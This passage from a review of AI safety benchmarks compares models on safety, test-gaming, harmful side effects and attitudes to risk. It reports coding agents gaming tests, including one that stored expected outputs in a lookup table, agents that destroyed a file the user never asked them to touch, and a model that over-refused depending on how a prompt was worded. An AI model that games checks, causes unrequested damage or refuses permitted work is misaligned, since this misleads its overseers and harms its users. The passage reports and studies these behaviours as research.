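Two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A model that refuses a task outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. The table gives both judges' average scores, with Qwen's first.

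| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39, 1.17 | 1.23, 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25, 2.06 | 1.39, 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (4-bit) | 2.31, 2.03 | 1.53, 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.72, 1.51 | 1.67, 1.72 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.46, 2.44 | 1.90, 1.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.60, 2.56 | 1.77, 1.34 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.44, 2.55 | 2.24, 1.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.52, 2.63 | 2.44, 2.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49, 2.66 | 2.62, 2.28 |

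The smallest Llama model scored poorly on both safety and helpfulness, so it was not being cautious. It mostly attempted the tasks, failed and took risks along the way. The two judges disagreed about the safety of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models. GPT-5 mini rated it the safest and Qwen rated it the least safe, but both rated it by far the least helpful.

The GPT-5 generation gives the clearest comparison, because its three versions were about equally helpful. Both judges rated the full-size model the safest and the nano version the least safe, so the larger model was more careful at a similar level of competence. One judge belonged to the same family as these models, but the Qwen judge ranked them in the same order.

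Release date mattered at least as much as size. GPT-5 nano scored higher for safety than the full-size GPT-4.1 with both judges. Training can also change a model's caution without changing its size. Plaut trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to prefer safe runs over unsafe ones. The Qwen model then asked the user to confirm the new dose of metformin. After further training for helpfulness, the models kept an average of 84% of their gain in safety, measured against models trained for helpfulness alone. Across all the training runs, however, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness.

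### Two measures of test-gaming

Coding agents usually work until their program passes a set of automatic tests. They can game those tests with a program that doesn't do what the user wanted. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether stronger models do this more often, largely because they count different things.

In May 2026, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The measure of gaming was the difference between the two pass rates,

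$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed fewer of the hidden ones. The models came from several developers, so differences in training could explain part of this trend.

Some of the gap came from blatant cheating. One agent, asked to write a compiler, stored the correct output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the table because it passed more visible tests.

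Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked individually but not in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features could not share information. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues don't regard such failures as deliberate gaming, but the failures still count towards the gap.

An honest but mediocre programmer would score badly. Suppose every feature works alone, but any two features clash 10% of the time. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ if the clashes are independent. Tests of single features all pass, so the gap is 47 percentage points without any cheating.

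*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. Similarly, larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulators often exploited flawed rewards more.

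But a model needs some skill to cheat successfully. The measured rate is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{tries to cheat}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries to cheat}).$$

When a test counts only successful cheating, a weak model can look more honest than a strong one even if it tries to cheat more often. For example, a weak model that tries to cheat on 60% of the tasks and succeeds half the time scores 30%, while a strong model that tries on only 40% and nearly always succeeds scores about 38%.

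Weak models' lack of ability thus makes them look worse on *SpecBench* and better on *ImpossibleBench*, so both trends could appear in a single set of models that are all equally inclined to cheat. A better measure would count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, on tasks that every model could solve honestly.

Training can also affect cheating more than capability does. *ImpossibleBench* found less cheating in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 than in the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. By contrast, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

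### Finished tasks with harmful side effects

An agent can also do what the user asked but damage something else in the process. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, call this harmful success and measure it with two automatic tests, one for the task and one for a particular kind of harm. In one example, the agent has to append one file's contents to another, using a script that won't append them twice if the user runs it again. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change.

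The benchmark, released in November 2026, is built from ordinary coding tasks. One model made small changes to the instructions, such as leaving a detail open, until another model completed the task and caused harm. The team kept the 150 best cases and tested four stronger agents on them. The last column of the table is derived from the others.

| Agent | Finished the task | Finished with harm | Finished safely | Safe, among finished |
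|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 47% |

The tasks were selected because they had already led other models to cause harm, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. They do show that tasks that led weaker models to cause harm can do the same to stronger ones. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 25 cases, and a majority accepted 84% as realistic tasks with valid tests for unintended harm.

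The two Claude models finished nearly the same share of tasks, so the newer one's lower rate of harm reflects greater care. The two GPT models had similar rates of harm, but the newer one finished more tasks and did so safely more often. Counting only harmful outcomes would have missed most of that improvement.

The final test included no small models. GPT-5.4 mini was used to build the benchmark, as one of the models that the altered tasks had to lead into harmful behavior. When GPT-5.5 wrote the changes, the search found a harmful success on 60.7% of tasks for GPT-5.4 mini and 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower rate doesn't show that the mini model is safer, because a case counted only if the model also finished the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a safety ranking.

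### Attitudes to risk

Asking models to choose between gambles removes most of the difference in skill, because the arithmetic is easy. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble is called its certainty equivalent, and a low value means that the model is risk-averse. A model that maximises expected value switches at about 9.5 rather than 10, because the offers were whole numbers.

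Small versions of GPT were not consistently more cautious. In the GPT-4.1 generation, the full-size model switched at 7.57, while the mini version switched at 10.02, which is slightly risk-seeking. GPT-5.4 nano was cautious, at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutral. In every generation, the smaller versions changed their answers more when the researchers altered irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Some of their apparent caution or boldness may therefore come from how the question was presented.

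The pattern was different for larger sums, where the small model was less cautious than the stronger models, which became more cautious as the stakes rose. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral whether the gamble was worth \$10 or \$10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the gamble's average value in exchange for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to giving up 24%.

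Newer models are generally closer to maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and found that the older ones usually stated the expected value correctly, even when they chose against it. In the older models' choices, the details of the situation more often overrode the numbers, while newer models tend to ignore those details. Inability to do the calculation may still explain some of the difference, because early GPT models moved closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering.

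Claude Opus 5 is an exception. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14, explaining that human oversight catches errors it might not notice. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same gamble with a guarantee of 34, they compared the averages and gambled. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but Opus 5's explanation at least addressed human oversight, which was the subject of the choice.

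The refusals of its successor, Opus 5.5, seem to depend on wording. On the same scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the guarantee came first. It also refused up to a third of the time on some gambles that had no story. Opus 5 refused none of these questions. Like some quantized models, Opus 5.5 seems to over-refuse.

A model's answers to hypothetical gambles may not predict what it does as an agent. In Chen, Su and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4.1 picked the harmful option over the safe one 13.5% of the time when asked to choose, but took it 20% of the time when acting as an agent.

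Two studies from July 2026 tested whether models have stable attitudes to risk when they have to act. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. Each model rated the danger and made decisions, so the researchers could compare how boldly models acted at the same level of perceived danger and tell whether a model had misjudged a risk or accepted it.

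In Sun and colleagues' study, five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others, so the evidence for a general trait depends on excluding it. Sun and colleagues argue that capability and attitude to risk are independent, because models with similar benchmark scores behaved differently, but they did not compare models by size.

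In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six leading models played poker. Playing against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to join about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models joined between 18% and 23%. Weak play probably doesn't explain all of this caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model, won 81% of the hands it entered, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4, though it won no more hands overall than GPT-5.4 did.

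When the six models played one another, however, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, so the same caution put Gemini at a disadvantage against bolder opponents. Rong and colleagues also raised the forced bets twentyfold without changing the number of chips each player had. Most models then joined fewer hands. Gemini's play hardly changed, but it already joined so few hands that it had little room to cut back.
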